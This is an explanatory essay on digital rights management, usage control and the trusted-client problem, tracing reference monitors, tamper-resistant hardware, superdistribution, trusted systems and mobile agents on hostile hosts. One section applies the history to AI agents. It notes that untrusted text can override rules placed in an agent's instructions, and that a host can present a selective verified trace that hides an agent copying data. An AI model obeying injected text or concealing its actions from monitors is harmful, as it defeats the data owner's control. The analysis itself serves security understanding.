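# Digital rights management, usage control and the trusted-client problem

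## What it means to control data after handing it over

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that attaches terms of use to digital works, such as films, e-books and office documents, and relies on the recipient's device to enforce them. Usage control is a more general theory. It extends access control, which determines who may use which data on a computer, to what happens during and after access, including after the data has left the provider. Both are difficult because the party that writes the rules does not control the machine that must enforce them. This problem has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. One organisation may write rules for data that will be handled by an agent another organisation runs.

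### Access control and the reference monitor

Access control began with computers that many people shared. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to a manager. The tutorial uses "permission" to mean one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is different from permission to change it.

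An administrator can write all such permissions into one table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user, or a program acting for one) and a column for each object (a file, a program, a device), and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. To enforce these permissions, some component has to intercept each attempted access, check it against the table and block it if it is not allowed.

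That component is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The threat that worried the Air Force's advisers was a legitimate user who writes a program to get around the operating system's controls. Against such a user, a reference monitor needs three properties:

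- It is always invoked. Every access passes through it. If some programs can go around it, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It is tamper-resistant. If a user can alter the monitor, its decisions are worth nothing.
- It is small enough to check. The security of the whole system rests on the monitor, so somebody has to be able to establish that it works correctly in every case.

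Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had already broken into it several times.

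The US standards institute, NIST, still defines a reference monitor by these three properties in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to a program that checks the actions of AI agents.

Anderson also said explicitly that the concept assumes someone else will identify the users reliably, protect the lines between users and machine, and keep the machine itself physically safe. The Air Force could reasonably assume this because it owned the computer and could lock the room.

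### When the data leaves

Those assumptions fail once the data moves to a computer that belongs to somebody else. Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for the wish to keep some control at that point. Their example is a person who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They judged that few computer systems offered such control and that the mechanisms were incomplete. Similarly, according to the NIST catalogue, an organisation can directly protect information only inside its own system. Once the information leaves, the organisation has to use agreements, inspections or tests to find out whether the recipient protects it adequately.

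Providers often don't mind what happens to data after they hand it over. In *Usage Control*, Sandhu and Park (2003) give the example of a bank customer who saves an account statement at home. The bank doesn't care about that copy as long as its own records are safe. A provider that does want to control the copy needs a reference monitor on the recipient's machine, which Sandhu and Park call a client-side monitor, as well as or instead of one on its own server.

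The *policy setter* writes a rule about how data, software or a service may be used. The *operator* controls the machine on which the data is used or the agent runs. An outside attacker has no rightful control of either party's machine and tries to break in. In digital rights management and usage control, the operator may be the adversary, whereas most computer security puts the policy setter and the operator on the same side, often as a single organisation defending itself against outsiders and unruly users.

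Anderson's malicious user was a guest on a machine that somebody else ran. A recipient who runs the machine can copy the disk, set back the clock, restore last week's backup or replace the monitor with a program that approves everything. Researchers in software protection call this a "man-at-the-end" attack. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) describes an attacker who has full control of the system and uses debuggers, simulators and decompilers on the software at leisure. The defender can rely only on protections built into that software, or on remote servers.

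Most operators who receive confidential data probably mean to keep their agreements. But a technical control that works only while the operator cooperates adds little to the operator's promise, beyond catching honest mistakes.

### A patient record with four rules

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to an insurer handling a claim. The hospital is the policy setter and the insurer is the operator. The hospital attaches four rules: only named staff may read the record, they may view it at most five times, nobody may forward it, and the insurer must delete it after 30 days.

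| Rule | What the hospital can check on its own server | What only the insurer's machine can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff only | Whether the person asking for the record has logged in under a name on the list | Who opens the copy after it arrives |
| At most five views | How many times the server has sent the record | How many times anyone opens a saved copy |
| No forwarding | That the server itself sends the record to nobody else | That nobody mails, prints or copies it onward |
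| Deletion after 30 days | That the server refuses requests from day 31 | That every copy disappears, backups included |

The hospital can enforce the list of names better than its other conditions. When it releases the record, its server is a proper reference monitor on a machine the hospital controls, and can refuse anyone not on the list, although a successful log-in shows only that someone typed the right password. After release, the insurer's administrator controls who can open the record by setting the insurer's file permissions.

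How well the hospital can enforce the limit of five views depends on how it delivers the record. It might keep the record on its own server and show it in a web browser on request. The server can then refuse the sixth request, but a clerk who saves the page on the first visit can read it fifty times without making another. Alternatively, the hospital might send a locked file with a viewing program that keeps the count. The count is then stored on the insurer's disk, where an administrator can return it to an earlier value by restoring a backup.

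The hospital's server can do almost nothing about forwarding, but commercial products show how much software on the recipient's computer can do. Microsoft's *Introduction to IRM for email messages* describes a feature of the Outlook mail program that lets a sender restrict forwarding, printing and copying. The restrictions are stored in the message file, so they travel with it. Microsoft warns that the feature cannot stop a recipient from retyping the text or photographing the screen, or a malicious program from capturing the content. Even a perfect monitor on the insurer's computer could not prevent the photograph, because it would control only that computer.

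The hospital has the least control over deletion. It can stop supplying the record, but it cannot delete the copies it has already supplied. A message from the insurer's machine confirming deletion does not prove that those copies are gone.

Health care has rules of this kind. HL7, the body behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, defines machine-readable labels that travel with the data. One instructs the receiving application to delete all copies after the immediate use. Another forbids any further use, including passing the record to other applications. According to HL7's *Security Labels*, the recipient has an obligation to enforce these labels, which are most effective when all the parties have agreed beforehand to abide by them. Local policy settles what counts as the "immediate purpose" and where "the application" ends. Such a label resembles the "Top Secret" stamp on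 a military document, which Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss. The stamp gives notice of a restriction, and the threat of severe penalties deters people from violating it.

### Secrecy, enforcement and detection

When the hospital asks for "control" over the record, it could mean any of three things, and a scheme may provide one without the others.

Secrecy means that the insurer never obtains the information in readable form. The hospital can keep information secret by not sending it. It can remove the psychiatric notes, or answer the insurer's question ("did this patient have the operation in March?") without releasing the record. Encryption protects the record from outside attackers in transit, but it does less to keep it secret from the insurer, whose staff need to read it to settle the claim. Once they can read it, it is no longer secret from them, whatever other rules apply.

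Enforcement means that the insurer's machine follows a rule whether or not the insurer wants it to. The five-view limit shows this clearly because it makes sense only for people who are allowed to read the record. The hospital wants the insurer's own machine to block the insurer's staff from a sixth view, even though the hospital is not trying to hide the record from them.

Detection means that the hospital finds out afterwards that somebody broke a rule. It prevents nothing directly, and it depends on traces. If the hospital puts a different reference number in each recipient's copy, and a forwarded record turns up at another company, the hospital can tell whose copy it came from. A sixth look at a saved copy, or a forgotten backup, may leave no trace outside the insurer's building. To detect those, the hospital would need a right to inspect, or logs that it has reason to believe. HL7's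 *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy*, a guide to putting the labels into practice, similarly lists the sender's ability to audit whether the receiver enforced the labels as an intended outcome. Detection also needs consequences, such as a lawsuit, a fine or the end of the contract, so it works better against an insurer with a licence to lose than against an anonymous recipient.

A policy setter can keep data secret by withholding it, and can detect violations partly through evidence from outside the operator's machine. But enforcement after release has to happen on that machine, so it requires a *trusted client*, which is software or hardware that the operator holds and the policy setter relies on to enforce rules against the operator. The *trusted-client problem* is that the operator can inspect, alter or replace the client. "Trusted" means only that the policy setter depends on the client,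 and Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* that this dependence is always misplaced on a general-purpose computer.

### When the recipient is an AI agent

The insurer might give the claim to an AI agent. The language model often runs on its vendor's computers, but the program around it, the *agent runtime*, often runs on the user's side, as *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) notes. The runtime holds the agent's instructions, calls its tools, keeps its memory and applies local permission rules. In this arrangement, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026), the operator controls the agent's objectives, instructions, tools and infrastructure, while the vendor sees only the calls to its model and an outsider such as the hospital sees only how the agent behaves towards it.

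The four rules fit this recipient badly. A log-in identifies an account, which several agents may share. An agent can read the record once and remember its contents in later tasks, so a count of views measures very little. Forwarding is hard to define because one request to an agent can set off a chain of sub-tasks across several connected systems or other agents, as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the agent cannot read the record without sending it there, so a strict rule against forwarding would stop the agent from doing its job. The rule on deletion would also have to cover the vendor's logs.

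A reference monitor that enforces the hospital's rules has to sit outside the agent's model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains why writing the rules into the agent's instructions does not create one. The rules reach the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted material they are meant to govern, and that material can override them, however carefully they are worded. The execution environment mentioned above is one monitor that sits outside the model. It intercepts an agent's requests to external services and refuses those that would disclose a user's data in ways the user has not permitted.

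A monitor outside the model still runs on the insurer's premises, so it helps the hospital only if the insurer installs it and leaves it alone. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2025) treats the host that runs an agent as the main adversary, able to replace the model, tamper with its inputs, and invent or suppress its outputs. The paper's system lets a remote party verify that an output came from the agent as declared, but it does not stop the host from choosing which outputs to show. An insurer could send the hospital a verifiable trace of its agent deleting the record and leave out the earlier run in which the agent copied it.

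## From software protection to trusted systems, 1980 to 1999

The first people to work on the trusted-client problem wanted to protect programs rather than records. A software company of the 1970s could rent out a program through a service bureau, a firm that sold time on its own large computer. The bureau's operating system let customers run the program without reading or copying it, counted their use for billing, and cut off anyone who stopped paying. Personal computers made this arrangement unattractive, because going back to a service bureau would take away much of what customers had gained by owning a computer. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Protecting Externally Supplied Software in Small Computers*, Kent (1980) reported that owners of such machines were already trading programs in breach of contract and copyright.

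### Sealing a program against the machine's owner

In Kent's analysis, the software vendor and the computer's owner each have a reason to distrust the other. The vendor wants customers to run the program without reading it, passing it on or secretly altering it. The owner wants to keep the program away from other files on the computer, because it may do harm in addition to its advertised job. Kent called this second requirement "confinement".

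A vendor who cares only about secrecy still needs to prevent alteration, because someone who can change one address in an output instruction may be able to make the program print its own code. Encryption alone is also not enough, because if every customer's copy opens with the same key, customers can share the program without learning what is in it.

Kent also considered data, imagining a database with a full copy on every member's computer, including entries that some members may not read. Each member depends on the database software to enforce the access rules on the other members' computers, even against their owners. A hospital that sends a record to an insurer is in much the same position.

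Kent's main tool was the tamper-resistant module, a sealed package around some of the computer's parts. While the package is intact, nobody outside can read or change what it holds, and breaking it open erases the contents. A single chip might be enough in some settings, while others would need a seamless metal case. Kent did not work out how to build a module but assumed that engineers could make one as strong as the software required, and the rest of his design depends on that assumption.

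Sealing a whole computer would be expensive and make repairs difficult, and a large disk is hard to erase at the moment somebody breaks in. Kent therefore sealed only some parts and used encryption to protect the rest. In his encrypted-bus design, the processor and the storage devices sit in separate sealed modules and encrypt whatever they send each other over the exposed wiring. In his encrypted-storage design, the sealed module contains the processor and usually the main memory, and ordinary disks outside it hold encrypted data.

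Kent's storage design detects tampering by an owner who cannot read an encrypted disk but can still rearrange its contents. When the module writes a block of data, it encrypts the block using the block's address and a version tag. It also adds an error-detecting code and records the current tag in a table. When it reads the block back, it can detect whether someone has altered it, moved it from another address or replaced it with an older version. The table can also be stored on the disk if the module protects it the same way. This would stop the insurer's administrator from resetting the count of five views by restoring last week's backup, because the restored block would carry an old tag. Kent had to loosen the check for archives, since people sometimes need an older version.

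A US patent issued in September 1979 had already addressed the same problem with a microprocessor that ran encrypted programs. Kent objected that the processor could not detect changes to code or data, so it could not keep reliable accounts or cut off a customer. He also said its secrecy was incomplete.

Sealing the program makes the owner's problem worse, because the computer now runs code that the owner cannot inspect. Kent offered two remedies. A third party could supply a sealed computer with a secure operating system that keeps the programs apart, but vendors and owners would both have to trust that third party. Alternatively, each vendor could supply its own module containing a sealed processor and memory, and the owner's processor would control which disks and other shared equipment each module could reach. Vendors and owners would then not have to trust each other or a third party,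 but every vendor would need a separate module, and Kent was unsure whether modules would ever be cheap enough.

### Superdistribution: free copies and metered use

Ryoichi Mori, a Japanese engineer, wanted to let people copy software as much as they liked and charge them for using it. History of Information's *Ryooichi Mori Invents Early Form of Digital Rights Management* dates the invention to 1983. Mori and Masaji Kawahara described it in English in 1990 under the name "superdistribution". Xu's *Superdistribution*, a summary of their paper, explains that the software circulates freely in encrypted form and its owner sets the terms and fees. Mori and Kawahara meant the scheme to rely on a device required in every computer, called the S-box, rather than on law or ethics. The S-box has its own processor, memory and clock, and it stores the key that decrypts the software.

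Cox (1992) explained the reasoning to American programmers in *Super Distribution and Electronic Objects*. It is hard to make a program count how often people have copied it, but easy to make it count how often it has run. A program written for superdistribution therefore calls the metering device each time the program runs. The device checks that the user has uploaded earlier usage reports and paid earlier bills, then adds to a count in protected memory. About once a month, the device sends its counts to a billing organisation, which charges the user and divides the money among the owners of the program and of any components inside it. A Japanese industry association had built a prototype on a chip that plugged into a Macintosh.

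The S-box has to resist tampering by its owner for the same reason as Kent's module, and Mori and Kawahara gave more detail on how to build one. They covered the protected region with layers of memory cells, spaced as little as three thousandths of a millimetre apart, so that nobody could drill through without destroying some. The device writes a random value into a cell and reads it back, then does the same with the opposite value. If either result is wrong, it repeats the test to rule out a passing fault and then tests the neighbouring cells. When the number of faulty cells passes a threshold, the device treats the faults as a sign of tampering.

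Cox worried that people might object to a usage monitor in every computer, and that legislators might ban the scheme for fear that someone would use the records for purposes other than billing. Manufacturers would also have to put the hardware into enough machines to make a market. Cox thought Japanese firms might build it into every computer they made and leave their American competitors behind. The concept lay dormant for quite a while, according to *On the Superdistribution of Digital Goods* (2008), but Park and Sandhu's *Originator Control in Usage Control* eventually used its combination of free circulation and controlled access as a basis for usage control.

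### Originator control

American intelligence agencies already had a rule like the hospital's against forwarding, but for paper documents. A recipient of a document marked ORCON ("originator controlled") may pass it on only with the originator's permission. This works on paper because the agencies trust the people who handle the documents. In *On the Need for a Third Form of Access Control*, a 1989 paper for the *Twelfth Annual National Computer Security Conference*, Richard Graubart of the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor, explained why computers could not enforce the rule.

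Secure computers of the time offered two kinds of access control. With discretionary access control, a file's owner chooses who may read it. With mandatory access control, the system decides by comparing the file's label with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the decision. The label gives a level, such as "Secret", and may add categories for particular subjects.

Suppose organisation X gives a file to organisation Y on condition that Z never sees it. Under discretionary control, Y can copy the contents into a new file, which Y owns, and give Z access to it. Under mandatory control, labels follow the data into copies, so a category that only X and Y hold would keep Z out. But if organisation W also wants to send Y something that X may not see, W needs another category. Every combination of originator and recipients needs its own, and Graubart knew of sites with thousands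 of combinations, far more than most secure systems could handle. National policy also fixed what each category meant, whereas an originator decides each ORCON release case by case.

Graubart proposed attaching to the data a list of permitted readers that only the originator may change. When a program reads the file, the list also attaches to the program, and every file the program then creates inherits it. A program that has read files from both X and W carries both lists, so only readers on both can open its output, and anyone else needs permission from both originators. One drawback is that a text editor would keep restricting everything it produced after opening an ORCON file. Graubart suggested clearing the list when the operating system wipes the program's memory and loads a new program into it.

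He called this propagated access control and accepted that it was weaker than mandatory control and that information might leak through indirect channels. McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) soon proposed a similar "owner-retained" control.

Graubart distinguished the *owner* of a file, who created it on the system, from the *originator*, who remains responsible for the data wherever it is copied. If Y copies X's data into a new file, Y owns the file but X is still the data's originator. This is close to the distinction between an operator and a policy setter, except that Y's programs run under an operating system that Y does not control. Park and Sandhu pointed out that the traditional solutions worked only inside a closed domain with a central authority. No such authority controls both the hospital's and the insurer's machines.

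### Stefik's trusted systems

Publishers who wanted to sell books and music over the internet had no common authority with their customers either. Mark Stefik of PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, proposed "trusted systems" for them in *Shifting the Possible* (1997). Others can rely on such a system to follow the rules attached to a digital work. If the customer has no right to copy the work, the system displays an error message instead of making a copy. If copying requires a fee and proof that the customer is over 18, the system checks both before copying.

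Before a sale, the seller's system has to establish that it is dealing with another trusted system. Each system has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, and whatever one key encrypts the other can decrypt. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The customer's system sends a certificate encrypted with the private key of a registry that the seller recognises. Stefik suggested a registry run by a publishers' association.
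2. The seller's system decrypts the certificate with the registry's public key. This shows that the certificate is valid, and gives the seller the public key of the customer's system.
3. An eavesdropper could have copied the certificate from an earlier sale. The seller's system therefore generates a random one-time number, or nonce, encrypts it with the customer system's public key and sends it over.
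4. The customer's system decrypts the number with its private key and sends it back unencrypted. Only a system that holds the private key can do this.
5. After several more messages, the two systems agree on session keys, which they use to encrypt this one conversation.

The seller can then send the work, with its rights attached, over a line that others may be tapping.

This protocol is good protection against eavesdroppers and impostors, but it proves only that whoever answered holds a certain private key. A customer who extracted the key from a trusted system could put it into a program that enforces none of the rules, and that program would pass the test. The scheme therefore depends on how well the customer's machine hides the key from the customer. Stefik spent little time on this. He noted that some vendors relied on software alone and others on a combination of hardware and software,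 with different vulnerabilities, but he treated them together because he thought their differences mattered much less than their similarities. That may be true for selling books, but the differences matter a great deal for the trusted-client problem.

An earlier design had at least tried to establish what software the other machine was running. Morrie Gasser and three colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation published it in the same National Computer Security Center proceedings as Graubart's paper. When their computer starts, its hardware calculates a short digest of the operating system being loaded and signs a certificate linking that digest to a new key for that system. A distant machine can check the certificate to find out which operating system is answering, which makes the design a forerunner of modern remote attestation. Its designers admitted that if someone compromised the operating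 system after startup, the change might go undetected.

Stefik expected some trusted systems to fail, so he proposed a new body, the "Digital Property Trust", to be run by representatives of publishers, vendors, librarians, consumers and others. It would certify trusted systems, since vendors could not credibly certify their own, and circulate lists of rogue machines. A small premium on each transaction would pay for insurance against losses.

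### A language for rights

A machine can enforce only terms it can interpret, so several companies were developing rights languages. The Xerox language had sixteen kinds of right. Transport rights covered copying, transferring and lending a work. Render rights covered printing a work and playing it, which included showing it on a screen. Derivative-work rights covered extracting part of a work, editing it and embedding it in something new. Each right could carry its own fees and conditions.

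*Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users* (Gladney and Lotspiech, 1998) includes a sample of the language for an imaginary work called "Fanciful". Licensed distributors need a machine of security class 5 and hand over a prepaid ticket for each copy they make. Ordinary buyers need only class 3. They pay a fee of 10 to copy the work and a metered charge to play it, but can delete or transfer it without paying. When a buyer makes a copy, the distributor's rights are removed from it, so the next owner cannot claim them.

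Stefik thought the word "copy" had caused much of the confusion about digital publishing. A computer copies a work into several kinds of memory before anyone can see it on the screen, and on an extreme reading each of those steps infringes copyright. He thought the law should care about the number of *usable* copies instead. The Xerox language therefore separates copying from transferring:

| Right | Sender's version afterwards | Recipient's version | Change in usable copies |
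|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Usable | Usable | One more |
| Transfer | Deleted | Usable | None |
| Loan | Locked until the loan ends | Usable until the loan ends | None |

A transfer, like a payment between bank accounts, either completes or does not happen. If something interrupts it, the recipient's machine deletes the partial copy and the sender's machine makes the original usable again. A loan ends without further contact between the machines, because both have clocks. When the loan period expires, the borrower's machine locks its copy and the lender's machine unlocks its own.

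All of this depends on the computers enforcing the rules. A transfer leaves the number of copies unchanged only if the sender's computer deletes the original, and a loan ends on time only if the borrower cannot set back the clock. Gladney and Lotspiech observed that the Xerox language could express a transfer, but that nobody had built a reliable implementation of one.

Stefik's colleagues at PARC objected that his approach gave users no way to make backups. He agreed that users have good reason to back up their purchases, but saw that a dishonest user could make a backup, sell the original, restore the backup and sell it again. Stefik proposed an encrypted backup that could only be used to restore the work, with restoration as a separate right. A publisher might give each buyer three restorations. After that, the buyer's machine would need approval from the publisher's server, which could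 refuse if it had received too many requests for the same copy. Because the publisher runs the server, a refusal does not depend on the buyer's machine as the first three restorations do.

Rights languages also gave publishers power that copyright law had not. US law allows some uses of a work without permission, as "fair use", but a person normally raises fair use as a defence after making the copy. The defence does not help someone whose machine blocks copying. Stefik acknowledged this, and doubted that designers would add a button for users who promise that their purpose is fair. He hoped competition would lead publishers to offer generous terms, and that his proposed trust would give special licences to librarians, researchers and teachers.

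### Containers and clearance centres

A publisher could also protect the work without controlling the customer's whole computer. Stefik described "digital envelopes", in which the publisher encrypts a work together with its rights and sometimes a small program to interpret them. The publisher then has to trust only the software that opens the envelope. The DigiBox, which Sibert and others described in 1995, was this kind of container.

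Gladney and Lotspiech of IBM described the company's version, the Cryptolope. The publisher puts several files into one package and encrypts each with a different key. The package also contains a readable description, the terms of sale and an encrypted list of the keys, which only a "clearance center" can open. Anyone may have the package. To get a file, a customer sends the center the terms, the encrypted keys and any personal details the publisher requires. The center checks that the customer meets the terms, records the sale and returns the keys for the purchased files, encrypted so that only this customer can read them.

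The clearance center is a server-side reference monitor, so its control largely ends once the customer has the key and the readable file. After that point, Gladney and Lotspiech preferred to rely on institutions. In a dozen pilot installations, IBM and a scientific publisher had delivered journals to libraries, which gave their readers limited, tracked access to unencrypted pages. Publishers cautiously accepted this because the libraries did not want to lose their licences, each article interested only a few scholars, and violations were easy to trace.

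### Barlow's leaking bottle

The essayist John Perry Barlow had argued in a widely read article that no digital container could keep its contents from leaking out, and that commercial publishing as people knew it therefore could not survive. Stefik agreed that a new economy of ideas was coming, but he thought Barlow had greatly underestimated the technology. He thought trusted systems and rights languages could give publishers more control over their works than before.

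Stefik then conceded much of Barlow's point. People can record anything they can see or hear, whether by photocopying a printed page, filming a screen with a camcorder or recording music from a loudspeaker. But he argued that such copies are imperfect, and that trusted systems would still prevent wholesale copying of perfect originals.

The value of this defence depends on the work. A camcorder recording of a screen is a poor substitute for the original film. But most of the quality is lost in that first recording, and if someone stores it as an ordinary file, every later copy will be just as good. Quality may hardly matter for a document, since a patient's diagnosis is as damaging in a blurred photograph as in the original record.

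Stefik also planned to trace copies that he could not prevent. His "trusted printer" would receive an encrypted document, bill for each printout and mark the pages with the rights holder's name and details of the printing. Visible marks would remind readers of the rules, while others would be hidden in the spacing of words or the dots of a picture in case somebody covered up the visible ones. The marks help detect copying rather than prevent it, and only if the copy turns up and the marks survive.

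### The objection in *D-Lib Magazine*

In May 1998, Gladney and Lotspiech attacked the idea of the personal computer as a trusted system in the online journal *D-Lib Magazine*. They thought it repeated work that engineers had abandoned some 15 years earlier and was still impractical for similar reasons.

IBM had also done the earlier work. A research team there had designed ABYSS, a tamper-resistant security coprocessor for personal computers, with an operating system that could enforce the kinds of rules a rights language expresses. In 1985 the team expected it to add less than $10 to the cost of a computer, but IBM's personal computer division refused it because it would raise the price without giving the buyer any direct benefit.

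Gladney and Lotspiech saw no reason to think buyers had changed their minds. They argued that enforcement would need hardware because users can easily bypass or replace software. But the world's 100 million personal computer owners would not pay for hardware that took away freedoms they already had. For example, they could redirect a print job to a file, which captures a readable version of any document.

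Gladney and Lotspiech also disliked the word "trusted". People trust other people, and they trust companies through contracts with penalties for breaking them, but nobody can make a contract with a machine. A company that runs a clearance center can promise that its computers will work as agreed, and it has a reputation to lose. Agreements with such companies would also be practical because there would be between 100 and 10,000 times fewer of them than individual users. Gladney and Lotspiech suggested calling what these companies offered "trustworthy services".

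The two authors worked for IBM, whose Cryptolopes competed with the Xerox approach, so they had an interest in the argument. Still, ABYSS was also an IBM project, and Cox had worried about the same commercial obstacle in 1992. The ABYSS story is good evidence that buyers and manufacturers had little reason to adopt such hardware. It is weaker evidence about security, because ABYSS never reached the many hostile owners who would have tested it.

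Gladney and Lotspiech allowed for two exceptions: legislation might force manufacturers to install such hardware, or companies might agree on it privately. Congress did legislate later that year, but against people who circumvent copy protection. Their main example of a private agreement was the DVD. Film studios scrambled their discs, and a manufacturer could learn how to unscramble them only by signing a licence that required copy protection in its players. Manufacturers signed because hardly anyone would buy a player that could not show Hollywood films. Gladney and Lotspiech expected the same licence to bring copy protection to the cables, televisions and recorders that people would connect to their players. This was possible because the industry was designing a new product, whereas personal computers were already in people's homes.

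Even if publishers could get their enforcement software onto home computers, the owners would need protection from it. Gladney and Lotspiech expected each publisher to send customers its own program for interpreting and enforcing its terms, so a computer might run code from thousands of companies unknown to its owner. This was Kent's confinement problem again. The usual proposal was a "sandbox", which isolates an imported program so that it cannot take over the machine. The programming language Java, which was designed to run on any type of computer, had a sandbox, but researchers had recently found a way out of it.

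## Mobile software agents on hostile hosts, 1995 to 2002

In the mid-1990s some researchers took up the reverse of the sandbox problem, which was how to protect a program from the computer running it. They expected people to send programs to run on other people's computers. A *mobile agent* is a running program that moves from one computer, or host, to another, taking its code, its data and a record of its progress so that it can continue where it stopped. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) dates the first such system, General Magic's Telescript, to 1994. A user could give an agent a task, disconnect, and collect the answer later. An agent could also travel to a large database and search it there, which might put less traffic on a slow network than sending the data.

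The agent's owner is the policy setter, and whoever runs the host is the operator. In DRM, the policy setter was usually a company and the operators were its customers. With mobile agents, the policy setter was often a customer who had to rely on a company's machine.

### What a shop can do to a shopping agent

Suppose a customer sends out an agent to buy a camera for at most $300. It visits three shops in turn, notes each price and buys from the cheapest. While the agent is at a shop, the shop's computer executes its code, so that computer must be able to read and change the agent's memory. This is the malicious-host problem, which Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, still described as largely unsolved. The second shop on the route has several ways to cheat:

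- It can read the agent's secrets. If the first shop asked $280, the second can ask $279 for a camera it would have sold for $220.
- It can alter the agent's decision, by changing the first shop's price to $380 or by skipping the comparison and going straight to the instruction that places the order.
- It can replay the agent. The shop keeps a copy, runs it with one price after another until it finds the highest price the agent accepts, and then presents only that run.
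- It can lie to the agent about the goods, or even about the date, because the agent has no clock of its own.
- It can refuse to run the agent, or fail to send it on to the third shop.

Three researchers at MITRE worked out in 1996 how much of this anyone could prevent. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, in *Security for Mobile Agents*, assumed that competitors or adversaries would own many of the hosts, since the most attractive uses of mobile agents involved companies that did not trust each other. They sorted the security goals into three groups:

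| Judgement in 1996 | Goals |
|---|---|
| Impossible on an untrusted host | Establish that the host's software is unaltered; make it run the agent correctly and to the end; make it send the agent where the agent asks to go; hide code, or data the agent needs there; let the agent carry a usable key |
| Easy with existing methods | Identify the agent's author and sender; detect changes to its code; encrypt it between cooperating hosts; let a host limit what the agent may do there |
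| Possible with new research | Write agents in a language that permits only safe operations; vary an agent's privileges during its journey; detect harmful changes to its data; limit which hosts may act on its behalf |

Farmer and his colleagues saw no reliable way to test a host. The host's owner was unlikely to let a stranger log in and inspect the software, and a checking program on the same machine might itself be a fake. The agent's owner could send test agents with known answers, but a careful cheat would behave properly except in a few important cases. The agent's owner usually could not check the result of a real task either, because an owner who already knew the answer would not have sent the agent. They made an exception for cases where the agent's owner had some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system, which made it possible to ensure that the right program was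 running.

Their example was an agent that compares fares on the computers of two competing airlines. The first airline finds that its rival is cheaper and changes the number of seats in the agent's order from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats at the rival, which turns away real customers because it believes the flight is full. A digital signature can prevent this fraud. The customer signs the parts of the agent that should never change, and the second airline checks the signature before accepting the order. A signature would protect the $300 limit in the same way, but it would not hide the limit or stop a shop from ignoring it on its own computer.

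Farmer and colleagues therefore recommended making critical decisions on a neutral host, such as the customer's computer. The agent could encrypt each price with the customer's public key, so that later shops could not read it or change it to anything meaningful. They also expected agents to make reservations and leave the payment to the customer, since an agent carrying a credit card number would reveal it. An agent used this way is safe, but it only collects quotations. The price limit stays on the customer's computer, which could have requested prices from the shops over the network without sending an agent.

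### Computing with encrypted functions

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin challenged the assumption that a host must be able to read whatever it executes. In their 1998 proposal, the owner encrypts a function and sends it to the host as a program. The host runs the program on its own data and returns a result that only the owner can decrypt.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the customer scores each offer by the formula *ap* + *bd*, where *p* is the price, *d* is the delivery time in days, and the weights *a* and *b* are secret. The customer encrypts the weights with a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

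E(*u*) × E(*v*) = E(*u* + *v*)

Multiplying E(*a*) by itself *p* times then gives E(*ap*), so the shop can calculate

E(*a*)^*p* × E(*b*)^*d* = E(*ap* + *bd*)

without learning either weight. The customer decrypts the answer and obtains the score. The method extends to other polynomials, because the shop can work out any powers and products of its own numbers before it starts.

Most programs are not polynomials, and even a simple test such as "is the price below $300?" has no short polynomial formula. In *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, Hohl (2000) noted that the technique covered only polynomials and rational functions, that nobody had implemented it, and that a protected agent could not safely give an untrusted host a readable answer.

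The restriction on readable answers is the most serious one for a shopping agent. According to *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, encrypted functions work only when the agent's owner alone learns the result. If the host is to receive some output, the owner must trust a third party at least minimally. The camera shop has to find out whether the agent is buying. If the agent's decision is readable on the shop's computer, the shop can run the agent with a price of $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten runs are enough to find any whole-dollar price limit up to $1,000, however well the encryption hides the program.

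Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, removed the restriction to polynomials. It allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data, which together can express any computation of a fixed size, though it is considerably slower than computing on unencrypted data. A shop could now compare its price with an encrypted limit and get an encrypted "yes" or "no".

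The customer still has the only key, and giving it to the shop would let the shop decrypt the limit as well. If the customer keeps the key, the shop has to send each answer to the customer's computer for decryption. That computer can refuse after the first request, which makes it a server-side reference monitor and prevents the ten-run search. But the agent can no longer complete a purchase while the customer is offline. The encryption also does not force the shop to run the program, enter its real price or apply the right function. Checking the calculation requires a separate proof, and the shop can still enter a false price even if the calculation is correct.

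The hospital from the earlier example could use this technique to let an insurer run calculations on a patient's record without reading it. Once the hospital decrypts the result for the insurer, the encryption does not limit what the insurer does with it.

### Code that stays secret for a limited time

In 1998, Fritz Hohl of the University of Stuttgart proposed a way to protect ordinary programs for a limited period. His method rewrites an agent so that it does the same work but is hard to analyse. A person with enough time would still work out how it functions, so the agent carries an expiry date, after which it and some of its data are no longer valid. A shop that discovers how to alter the agent after that date can do nothing with it, because the agent can no longer move to other hosts or deal with them.

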